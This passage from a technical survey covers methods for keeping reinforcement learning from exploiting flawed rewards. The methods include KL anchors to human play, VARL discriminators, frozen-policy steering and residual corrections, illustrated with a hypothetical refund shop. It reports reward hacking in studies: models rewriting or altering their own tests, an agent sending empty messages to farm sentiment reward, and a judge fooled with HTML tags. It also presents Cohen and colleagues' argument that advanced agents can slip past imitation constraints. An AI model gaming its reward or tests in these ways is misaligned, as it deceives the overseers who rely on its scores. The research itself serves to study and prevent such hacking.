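Warm-up affects only the start of training, so later updates can undo it. The tool-use researchers therefore alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation. They ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5, collected the questions on which every attempt had failed, and trained the model on correct solutions to them. They then repeated this with longer stretches of reinforcement learning. In a second version, a larger language model also explained what had gone wrong in Qwen2.5's attempts, and Qwen2.5 trained on these explanations too.

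The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5 in percent. The last two columns come from ACEBench.

| Training | Tasks like those in training | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised only | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
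| Alternating, with correct solutions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating, with solutions and comments | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Alternating stabilized training and gave the best scores on familiar tasks. It also worked for Qwen3, which reached 23.25% with correct solutions and 19.5% with comments added. But every trained version of Qwen2.5 did worse on new tools than the original model, especially in a new format, because the supervised examples had tied the model's skill to one call format. A model trained this way could fail as soon as the shop's payment provider changed the layout of the refund command.

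Adding correct solutions or hints to the reinforcement learning updates worked badly. When the researchers replaced one of every eight attempts with a correct solution, Qwen2.5 scored 1.5% and Qwen3 scored 0%. When they gave hints for two of every eight attempts instead, the models scored 0% and 0.75%, respectively. They suspect the solutions and hinted attempts were too unlike the model's own attempts, so learning from them changed its outputs too quickly.

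### Self-collected demonstrations in robotics

Training can also include a cloning loss in every update. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* with Octo-small, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They trained it on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, starting with only ten demonstrations per task.

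Their method has two parts. The policy outputs four consecutive actions as a chunk, and PPO applies its probability ratio and clip to the whole chunk. The loss then combines PPO with cloning:

$$L=\beta_t\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}}+L_{\mathrm{clone}},\qquad \beta_t=\tanh\!\left(\frac{t}{40{,}000}\right).$$

Training begins as pure imitation because $\beta_0=0$. PPO's weight rises to 0.76 after 40,000 of the 500,000 steps and is close to 1 after 100,000. This delay gives the network that estimates future rewards time to become accurate.

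Imitating the ten original demonstrations would soon limit a policy that had outperformed them. Wang and colleagues therefore add to the demonstration set the robot's own successful attempts that take no longer than the longest original demonstration.

The average success rate was 93%. Supervised training reached 70% with ten demonstrations per task and 89% with a hundred, while plain PPO reached 24% and failed completely on five of the ten tasks. The robot also found quicker ways to finish. On a task that involves pushing an object, success fell from 77% to about 40% without chunks. It barely improved on supervised training if the demonstration set never changed, and it fell by roughly 10% if the set accepted the robot's attempts without restriction. (A hundred ordinary demonstrations did better still on this task, at 96%.)

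The method prevents collapse by repeatedly training on behavior that worked. But it selects that behavior only by the task's success signal and completion time, so it would also accept a fast exploit. A shop that used star ratings as the success signal would soon add quick, unjustified refunds to its demonstrations, and the anchor would then reinforce them.

### Human play in Diplomacy

The best-known tests of a KL penalty toward a human-imitation policy come from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players move at the same time and usually need to cooperate to do well. The tests used a version without conversation, so players could signal their intentions only through their moves.

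*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes piKL, an algorithm that chooses an agent's moves in a game. As in penalized reinforcement learning, the objective is the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, here one trained to imitate human players. But piKL applies the penalty while searching for a move and doesn't change the network's weights.

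The penalty limits how far the agent can move from human play. Copying the clone incurs no penalty, so the best policy's score minus its penalty must be at least the clone's score. The penalty, $\lambda$ times the divergence, therefore cannot exceed the reward gained over the clone. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $1/\lambda$, or 10 nats when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the clone and scored about 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. With a lighter anchor, $\lambda$ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

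In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used the penalty during reinforcement learning. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play while the penalty anchored it to a fixed model trained to imitate human players. They compared it with DORA, which learned through self-play from random weights without human data, and with DNVI, which started from an imitation model but trained without the penalty.

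Both DORA and DNVI drifted away from human play as training continued. In games against a mixture of other agents, Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, depending on its settings, while DNVI scored 15% and DORA 13%. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. The anchor to human behavior therefore had to stay in place throughout training, not just at the start.

The two versions of Diplodocus also played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. They averaged 27% and 26%, the highest scores among participants who played more than two games. DORA averaged 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

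These experiments also provide some evidence about exploitation. An agent's score against copies of itself is a proxy for its score against people. DORA scored very well on this proxy by learning conventions that only its copies shared, and the human anchor prevented that. But Diplomacy has an archive of human games to learn from, and the people in those games chose from the same moves as the agent. Neither is true of a new tool unless people did the same job before it arrived.

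### A discriminator that rewards resemblance

A KL penalty needs probabilities from the clone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid this by training a discriminator to estimate the probability that an output came from the demonstrations rather than from the model. Their method is called VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ is

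$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes the test}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

The first factor is 1 if the output passes and 0 otherwise. The second is the discriminator's estimate, computed from the features that $\phi$ extracts. Because the factors multiply, an output that fails gets zero reward, however human it looks.

The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes. If $\rho(z)$ is the probability of features $z$ in the demonstrations and $\pi(z)$ their probability in the outputs it compares, the best possible discriminator is

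$$D^*(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}.$$

Features that the model overuses therefore lose reward. Suppose hacks make up 10% of the demonstrations but 90% of the model's passing outputs. If the discriminator recognizes hacks as a group, it gives a hack a reward of 0.1 and an honest solution 0.9. This also counteracts collapse, because an answer's reward falls as the model repeats it more often.

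Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** The demonstrations were 22,000 corrections by human programmers. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with small edits like those people make. Reinforcement learning on the test alone reached similar accuracy but usually rewrote the whole program. Supervised training kept edits small but didn't reliably fix the bugs.
- **Writing stories.** The reward was whether a language model preferred the new story to a human one, and the demonstrations were 25,000 stories from Reddit. VARL raised the share of stories that a different judge preferred from 2% to 22%. Training without the discriminator scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.
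- **Countdown-Code.** The model could again rewrite its own test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to a model trained on an honest test.

In the story task, a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues got steadier training by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead. For bug fixing, they removed the model's reasoning and gave the discriminator only the code.

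Feature extraction also helps when the action space is new. Clerks who issued refunds by hand never wrote the new command, but a feature extractor can reduce both their records and the model's commands to a claim and an amount. The discriminator can then compare these features without a human example of the command.

### The flawed test and the weak KL penalty

In Countdown-Code, Damani and colleagues also tried the standard recipe of a supervised warm-up followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the warmed-up model. The model cheated in more than 96% of cases at every penalty weight they used (0, 0.001 and 0.01), while VARL reduced cheating to 1%.

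They attribute the difference to KL working token by token, whereas the discriminator judges a whole output. A cheating answer reuses most of the tokens in an honest one, so it can stay close to the reference. This explanation is incomplete, because the divergence summed over tokens also covers the whole output. The KL weights and the reference policy probably matter more. About 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. If the reference cheated that often, a policy that always cheated would diverge from it by 2.3 nats. At the largest weight, the penalty would be 0.023 points, while passing the test earned one point.

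Li and colleagues needed a weight of 0.3 in their tiny multiplication model to keep the share of wrong answers at its starting level. That is thirty times the largest weight in the Countdown-Code experiment. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty reduced hacking in coding tasks, but mostly by preventing useful change. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The Countdown-Code result therefore shows that a discriminator beat a very weak KL penalty toward a contaminated reference, but not how a stronger penalty or a clean reference would have performed.

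VARL's 1% hack rate is lower than its theory predicts. An ideal discriminator would stop discouraging hacks once they made up 10% of the model's passing outputs, the same share as in the demonstrations. Hacking rose around step 30 of training and then fell almost to zero, possibly because the discriminator also trains on a stored sample of older outputs and so continued to associate hacks with the model. Once the model stopped trying hacks, reinforcement learning could no longer reward them.

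The 1% could also be too low. To measure true accuracy, Damani and colleagues run the model's solution file against the original test. This catches a rewritten test but might miss a changed target, because the target is in the solution file. Khalifa and colleagues found that the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated by changing the target when they trained it without a warm-up. Damani and colleagues' warm-up may have steered it toward rewriting the test instead.

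Multiplying the two rewards mattered here. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a detected hack still earned a point for passing, and the method did much worse. But multiplication can't help much when the right action rarely passes. Suppose a good customer rating counts as passing, and customers give one to 90% of payments but only 5% of refusals. Suppose also that clerks refuse 95% of false claims. If an ideal discriminator is trained to tell the clerks' decisions from the policy's outputs, using only the outputs that passed, as in VARL, the two actions earn equal rewards when the policy pays about 40% of false claims. That is much better than paying all of them, but eight times the clerks' rate of 5%.

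Damani and colleagues say they reduced, but did not eliminate, the instability of this kind of training. They leave settings with few demonstrations or noisy tests for later work, and a new refund tool could easily have both.

### Why imitating a trusted policy may not be enough

Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitation anchor would fail to constrain a sufficiently advanced agent even if the shop had plenty of clean demonstrations, an accurate clone and a substantial KL penalty. Their proof shows how a reward-seeking policy can stay close to an ideal Bayesian imitator after an unprecedented event.

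The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program that describes them. For each hypothesis, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event $E$ occurs and then pursues reward. The twin's program is longer by at most

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward to be maximized, $v$ the reward level to reach, $\xi$ the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

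Until $E$ happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. The twins therefore keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. After $E$, the imitator gives every course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the divergence of that policy from the imitator is at most

$$\Delta\log 2$$

nats. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, this would be about 21 nats for the rest of the agent's life, however long that lasted.

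More demonstrations hardly help. They can only reduce the number of simple events that are unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Constraining total variation distance instead of KL would be worse, because only actions that maximize the proxy reward would gain probability, even if the reference were the trusted policy itself.

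### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with one copy of Mixtral playing the student and Mixtral also serving as the reference. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a separate sentiment model. They gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence over each 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

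The agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the sentiment model scored each one as neutral, worth a reward of 0.5. Empty messages take few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more messages. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral predicted more empty messages, so continuing used little of the budget.

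GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. A 10-nat budget lets an agent always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the reference but moved more than 10 nats from the teachers whom the reference imitates.

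With the same total divergence budget, the teacher was silent as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more often at 20 nats. A low divergence per token therefore does not rule out large changes in behavior over a long episode.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple behavior that demonstrators would avoid, but not that the best reward-seeking policies are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. The experiment also used a general text predictor as its reference, and a model trained on actual teaching might have made silence much less likely.

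A reader replying to Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong suggested applying the penalty at several scales, to single tokens and to summaries of the text. VARL's story summaries follow a similar idea. Summarizing can't increase the total divergence, so the penalty on summaries would need its own, larger weight.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over all plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators. A pessimistic one gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it:

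$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\nu(a),$$

where $\mathcal M_\alpha$ is the set of plausible hypotheses and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the set larger. These probabilities can add up to less than one. The imitator uses the rest to ask a person for help.

Suppose three plausible models predict that the shop's clerks pay claims without receipts 0%, 1% and 3% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never pays such a claim on its own. It refuses 97% of the time and asks for help the other 3%. Any policy that pays such a claim on its own would have infinite divergence from this reference.

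If the true description of the clerks is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerks do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the clerks, so a limit on the first also limits the second. With a small enough $\alpha$, the probability that the true description stays in the set forever is as close to 1 as desired. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

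Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real model. One could train several clones and take the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the clones may all miss the same possibility. The method also limits how far an agent can improve on people, which Cohen and colleagues accept for the sake of safety.

### When demonstrations are few

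Scarce data makes the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe more common. With ten demonstrations of a new tool, almost everything that happens next is unprecedented. Even in a familiar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out many actions. Laplace's rule, a simple Bayesian estimate for a choice between two actions, gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ to an action that has not appeared in $n$ examples. If clerks refused all ten claims in the records, the rule gives payment a probability of 8%, and a policy that always pays has a KL divergence of 2.5 nats from the imitator. With a thousand refusals, the divergence is 6.9 nats, an increase of only 4.4 nats from a hundred times as much data.

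Real clones often have the opposite fault and are too certain where they have no data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* measured this in a simulated robot hand that learns to open a door. The clone was a neural network that outputs an average action and a variance. The variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. As with latent vectors, even a small difference in action then produces an enormous divergence, so in unfamiliar positions the penalty keeps the robot close to actions that the clone has only guessed.

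The paper fixes this by using a Gaussian process as the reference policy, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Robots trained with this reference learned much better on several tasks because the penalty weakened in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Setting a minimum variance would not have been enough, since the penalty would still have pulled the robots toward the reference's bad predictions.

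This repair stabilizes training but does not protect against exploitation in unfamiliar situations, where the corrected reference permits almost anything. Cohen and colleagues' theorem describes this freedom. With scarce demonstrations, a KL penalty is therefore either too strict or too loose in unfamiliar situations.

Asking people for help avoids this choice if they can answer. A shop with ten demonstrations would at first send nearly every claim to a clerk, and each answer would become another demonstration. A robot arm that needs several commands a second can't wait for a person to answer, and no person could say which latent vector should come next.

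## Limiting new actions through an existing policy

An imitation anchor pulls a policy toward demonstrations, but reinforcement learning can still change every weight. A stricter design freezes the trained policy and lets a new component act only through it. The component might choose the frozen policy's random input or add a small correction to the policy's output.

### Choosing the noise for a frozen robot policy

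Many robot policies are diffusion models. Like the image models described earlier, they start from Gaussian noise and remove it in steps, until a motor command remains. If the steps add no randomness of their own, the starting noise $w$ and the situation $s$ fully determine the command $a$:

$$a=f(s,w).$$

Training on demonstrations adjusts $f$ so that ordinary Gaussian noise produces roughly the demonstrators' mix of commands.

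In DSRL, the method introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), a small network selects the noise $w$, which would otherwise be drawn at random. The frozen policy turns $w$ into a command, and the robot carries it out and receives a reward. The learning algorithm treats $f$ as part of the environment and $w$ as the action, and it needs no access to the frozen policy's weights. Although the noise is a new action space, the Gaussian distribution is a meaningful reference there, because the robot behaves like its demonstrators when $w$ is drawn from it.

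Different noise vectors often lead to nearly the same command, and one version of DSRL uses this. It trains one network to estimate the value of commands from the robot's experience. It also runs Gaussian noise samples through $f$ and trains a second network to match the first network's estimates for the resulting commands. The second network can therefore estimate the value of noise vectors the robot has never tried. On one simulated task, this version needed about half as much data.

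DSRL learns quickly enough to use on real robots. A policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 episodes of steering, it succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard method that learned from the same demonstrations without a frozen policy never succeeded. Wagenmaker and colleagues also steered $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. It turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 trials before steering and in 18 of 20 after 80 episodes.

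### From a box of noise to a sphere

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the frozen policy turns any noise into a command like those in its training data. But they also caution that its output may be unreliable for noise that is unlikely under the Gaussian, because such noise was rare in training. They therefore keep every component of $w$ between $-b$ and $b$, and choose $b$ for each task.

A box fits Gaussian noise poorly in many dimensions. The steering network for $\pi_0$ output 32 numbers. With $b=1$, used for one simulated task, only about one Gaussian draw in 200,000 falls inside the box. With $b=2.5$, used for the real robot, two thirds of draws do, but the corners of the box are 2.5 times as far from the center as typical noise. $\pi_0$ evidently still worked with some unusual noise, since steering raised its success on the simulated task from about 20% to nearly 100%.

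Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, use a sphere instead. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all Gaussian vectors have a length close to $\sqrt d$. Their method trains the frozen policy's equivalent on noise of exactly that length and rescales the steering network's output to match:

$$w=\sqrt d\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $v$ is the network's raw output. The network can then choose only a direction.

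Their ablations explain the change. With ordinary Gaussian noise and no limit, the steering network kept increasing the length of its vectors, which gave the policy unfamiliar inputs. With a limit of 2 on each component, the network often got stuck near the boundary, where the gradient almost vanishes. Both versions performed much worse than the sphere.

Im and colleagues also use a policy that generates a command in one step, so gradients from the value estimate can pass through it to the steering network without a second value network. On four real tasks with 50 demonstrations each, their method had the highest success rates, while their version of DSRL never succeeded at plugging in a light bulb. Both methods learned from fixed data in this comparison, whereas DSRL could practice in its own paper's robot experiments.

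### Rare actions from ordinary noise

A steering network can make rare actions common even when it supplies only ordinary noise. Suppose the shop's frozen model draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each claim without a receipt and pays if the number is above 0.99, so it pays 1% of these claims. If a steering network always supplies 0.995 instead, the model pays all of them, even though 0.995 is as likely as any other number. The sphere has the same weakness, because a network can choose only from the 1% of directions that lead to a rare action.

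*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) shows this in robots too. Its method feeds a frozen policy the same noise vector at every step and searches for the vector that works best. Compared with fresh random noise, the best vector improved success on 46 of 51 tasks. When the task was picking up a block, the best of six vectors raised success from 80% to 98%, but another succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. A search using a mistaken reward could have selected the second vector.

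In another task, a simulated robot had to pass three rows of obstacles. Without steering, the frozen policy occasionally took a route that appeared nowhere in the demonstrations. Some vectors made it take that route consistently, so steering can make an occasional imitation error consistent.

Designers can limit this by penalizing the noise distribution's KL divergence from the Gaussian. Passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the divergence between them, so the actions diverge from the frozen policy's by no more than the noise diverges from the Gaussian. This method doesn't require a density for the actions, which makes it attractive for continuous vectors. The steering network has to stay random, since a single fixed vector has infinite divergence from a Gaussian. If it outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and identity covariance, the divergence is $\|\mu\|^2/2$.

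DSRL has no such penalty. It restricts the noise to a box, which rules out extreme values, and its online runs add an entropy bonus, but neither ensures that the robot's rare actions stay rare. For the shop, the noise penalty would work much like the original KL penalty, and always choosing a number above 0.99 would incur a penalty of 4.6 nats, but the frozen policy would still have to be a good reference.

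### Corrections to a frozen policy's action

A residual policy leaves the noise alone and adds a learned correction to the frozen policy's command. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, compute the final command as

$$a=a_{\mathrm{frozen}}+\delta,\qquad -\xi\le\delta_i\le\xi,$$

where $\delta_i$ is one component of the correction. A schedule sets $\xi$, between 0 and 1, to keep early exploration near the frozen policy. There is no other penalty for departing from it, so that the result depends less on the frozen policy's quality.

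The success rate fell at first because the corrections led robots into unfamiliar situations. It later passed 95% on all of the more than 120 tasks for which Xiao and colleagues report results. They then trained the original policies on the corrected behavior. One of these policies, OpenVLA, improved from 91.8% to 99.2% on average over three groups of simulated tasks.

The bound $\xi$ limits the distance between the corrected action and the frozen policy's action, so it works even when the frozen policy is deterministic and KL divergence would be infinite. Unlike a KL penalty, it also limits the worst case. If the shop's frozen model outputs a refund of zero for a false claim and the correction can add at most 5 dollars, the shop loses at most 5 dollars on that claim, however highly the customer rates the refund.

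But small corrections can add up. The robots' commands are changes in position, so fifty corrections of one millimeter in the same direction can move a hand by five centimeters unless the frozen policy compensates. The limit disappears if the schedule raises $\xi$ far enough. When commands run from −1 to 1 and $\xi$ is 1, the correction can turn a command of zero into any other command.

Results with residual policies vary. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried an earlier residual method on $\pi_0$ and saw no significant improvement, while Xiao and colleagues succeeded with the same base model. This may be because the second group first filled the training data with the frozen policy's successes and pretrained the value estimate on them, though the tasks also differed.

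### Decoders trained on motion

Records of the new actions may still help even if no complete policy exists for them. Jing and colleagues first train an encoder to compress a stretch of robot movement into one vector and a decoder to turn the vector back into movement, using no images or instructions. The decoder then becomes the action head of a model that takes images and instructions as input. Across 13 tasks, models with this head learned faster and succeeded more often than models that learned movement from scratch, and the gains were largest where demonstrations were scarce.

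The decoder provides a better starting point than random weights, but it sets no lasting limit because later training continues to change it. Freezing the decoder would set a lasting limit, mainly against collapse. A decoder trained only on movements has learned how robots move but not when a movement is appropriate. Similarly, a frozen decoder trained on valid refund commands would preserve their syntax but could still pay a false claim.

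A fixed vocabulary of movements makes a KL penalty possible as well. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, an encoder converts robot movements into tokens from a learned list, and a language model learns to predict them. The researchers then attach a new head that outputs continuous commands. They have no reference for that head, so they penalize the language model's token probabilities for drifting from a frozen copy:

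$$L=L_{\mathrm{head}}+\alpha\sum_{\ell}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\mathrm{policy}}(y_\ell)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_\ell)\right).$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$, and $L_{\mathrm{head}}$ trains the head to imitate recorded robot movements. With the new head, the model averaged 62.7% success on a set of real tasks, compared with 58.7% for the version that outputs tokens.

The penalty preserves the knowledge the head uses but doesn't limit the head's commands. In this work, imitation limits them. If reinforcement learning on a faulty reward replaced imitation, the head could learn bad commands without any change in the token probabilities.

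### Latent tokens that a decoder can read

Latent reasoning has no record of correct vectors, but a decoder can translate vectors into something people can check. Zheng and Lee train a second language model to turn each group of latent tokens back into the written equation it replaced. During reinforcement learning, they decode the model's reasoning and compute its coherence, the share of decoded equations whose results reappear in another step or in the final answer. The reward is

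$$R=(1+0.1\,C)\,R_{\mathrm{correct}}+0.5\,R_{\mathrm{format}},$$

where $C$ is the coherence and the other two terms are 1 or 0. Coherence can therefore add at most 0.1 points, and only to a correct answer.

Before reinforcement learning, correct answers tended to come with more coherent reasoning than wrong ones. Training raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 45.8% to 47.7%, and accuracy was lower without the coherence term. With only coherence and format rewards, accuracy reached 46.7%, so coherence provides some useful guidance without an answer key.

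However, it is a weak constraint. A model working out 12 × 15 could produce vectors that decode to "12 × 10 = 130" and "130 + 50 = 180". The first result should be 120 and the 50 should be 60, but coherence would still be perfect because 130 reappears in the second equation and 180 is the correct answer. The model might also learn vectors that decode well but play no part in its answer. Zheng and Lee hope that the coherence term discourages such shortcuts, but a stronger coherence reward would also increase the incentive to produce vectors that decode well. One test would be to change a latent token and see whether the answer changes as its decoded text implies.

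### Comparing outcomes when actions cannot be compared

The shop's clerks never wrote the refund command, so their records contain no probabilities for it. The records do show outcomes, such as whether a customer received money and how much. If every new command also leads to an outcome of this kind, the shop can compare the model's outcomes with the clerks' outcomes.

Let $P$ be the trained policy's distribution over commands, $P_o$ the resulting distribution over outcomes, and $Q_o$ the clerks' distribution over outcomes. The shop can penalize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_o\,\|\,Q_o)$ without knowing the probability that a clerk would write a given command.

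To see what this penalty leaves out, imagine that the clerks had used the new command, with some distribution $Q$ that led to the same outcomes $Q_o$. If each command has a definite outcome, the divergence over commands splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_o\,\|\,Q_o)+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P_o}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)\right].$$

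The last term compares the commands that the policy and the clerks would use to reach the same outcome $o$. It can't be negative, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_o\,\|\,Q_o)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Comparing two policies only by their outcomes can hide a difference between them but can't create one. This also holds when outcomes are partly random, as long as the chance of each outcome given a command doesn't depend on which policy issued it.

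The same inequality makes a noise penalty safe for steering, because actions come after noise and limiting the noise therefore limits the actions too. A limit on outcomes, which come after actions, does not restrict the choice between actions that look the same in the shop's records.

An exploit escapes the penalty if it changes something the shop doesn't count as part of the outcome. If the shop records only amounts, a 20-dollar refund to the wrong card looks the same as one to the right card. A command that skips the fraud check, or one that causes losses after the shop stops measuring, may also look normal. The policy could also corrupt the comparison if its commands can edit the records the shop uses to compute outcomes.

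Averages can hide errors that are much more common. Suppose 60% of claims are justified and the clerks pay exactly those. A policy that pays every false claim and a third of the justified ones also pays 60% of all claims. Its outcome divergence is zero, but it decides only 20% of claims correctly. Comparing outcomes separately for similar claims would help if the records contain information that distinguishes justified claims from false ones.

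Describing outcomes in more detail exposes more exploits but requires more data. A thousand past refunds may be enough to estimate how often clerks paid within each of five price ranges, but not to estimate the probability of every combination of customer, product, card and amount. Damani and colleagues' discriminator avoids estimating these probabilities separately, though it too can detect only differences that appear in its features.

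Because of this loss of information, a penalty on outcomes leaves the policy free to find a better way to reach a familiar result with a new tool, if one exists. For example, a refund that takes one command instead of four incurs no penalty if the customer receives the same money.

### What a frozen policy prevents a robot from learning

A frozen policy can also rule out the behavior designers want. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that a policy trained on very narrow data may leave too few options to steer toward, and that they can't predict how much steering will help. Im and colleagues say that steering cannot recover behavior the underlying policy failed to learn from its data.

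Success rates before steering are a poor guide to this ceiling. In one set of tests, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies on fixed data, froze them, and then steered them using the same data. The table shows success rates in percent for six tasks on which the frozen policy always failed before steering. The last column gives the best result among the other methods they compared, most of which train a new policy on the data.

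| Task | Frozen policy | Steered with DSRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 0 | 40 | 91 |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Moving two cubes | 0 | 53 | 36 |
| Handling several household objects | 0 | 88 | 76 |
| 3-by-3 button puzzle | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4-by-4 button puzzle | 0 | 37 | 26 |

In four tasks, the frozen policy evidently contained useful movements but never combined them into a success. The two zero results may reflect missing movements or a failure to find the right noise, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

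*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, alongside its own method of updating every weight of a diffusion-style policy. (Despite the shared surname, this is a different group from the one that searched for fixed noise vectors.) Each method started from the same imitation policy, which succeeded at most half the time, and received no demonstrations during reinforcement learning. Steering fell short on kitchen tasks, where the starting policy was weak, and on tasks that needed precise hand movements. A residual method did well on the hand tasks, which needed only small corrections, but was poor or unstable on the kitchen tasks and most of the others. Combining steering with corrections helped on one insertion task but still did worse than updating the whole policy.

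The researchers were testing their own method, and they suspect that their choice of base policy contributed to DSRL's instability. Their method was also less effective on the hand tasks than on other tasks. Even so, the results fit the two designs, because steering reuses existing movements and a small correction adjusts them.

Updating the whole policy removes the ceiling but makes exploitation easier. In the *OGPO* experiments, the robot lost a point for every step until it finished, and training relied on a learned estimate of future reward. The policy exploited errors in that estimate and rushed, and its success rate stalled or fluctuated. When the estimate came from camera images, the policy did not improve. Adding a loss for imitating the policy's own successful attempts helped in the simpler settings.

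Freezing the policy doesn't remove this problem either. Patil, Biza and colleagues found that DSRL failed to improve $\pi_0$ when it had to choose all 1,600 noise values separately. They attribute this to value estimates that were too high for noise the robot had rarely tried. Wagenmaker and colleagues had avoided this by choosing 32 values and repeating them for all 50 commands in a sequence, which further narrows the range of possible behavior.

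How much steering can achieve for the shop depends on whether the frozen model ever writes a correct refund command. If the model writes one in every 10,000 attempts, steering would need about 10,000 attempts to find the first example. As with a quantilizer, adding correct examples before freezing the model would work better.

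## Making the reward harder to exploit

The shop could change the reward instead of restricting the policy. The chemistry team did this when it added a precision term to its reward. Gradient regularization and myopic training don't need a reference policy, but worst-case optimization still does. Pessimistic scoring needs examples of typical behavior, and reward repair needs a second policy to compare with the trained one.

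### Gradient regularization

Some exploits depend on small details. In one experiment, a language model learned to fool a language-model judge by adding brackets and HTML tags to its answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that such exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slightly different policy would score much lower. Their method steers training toward broad peaks.

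Let $\phi$ be the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ its expected proxy reward. Training maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ records how quickly the reward changes with each weight, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak. But training keeps moving around the top, and on a sharp peak the gradient is already large a short distance away.

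Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would take second derivatives, so the method estimates it from two ordinary gradients. With $g(\phi)=-\nabla_\phi J(\phi)$,

$$\nabla_\phi\,\tfrac12\|g(\phi)\|^2\;\approx\;\frac{g(\phi+\varepsilon g(\phi))-g(\phi)}{\varepsilon}.$$

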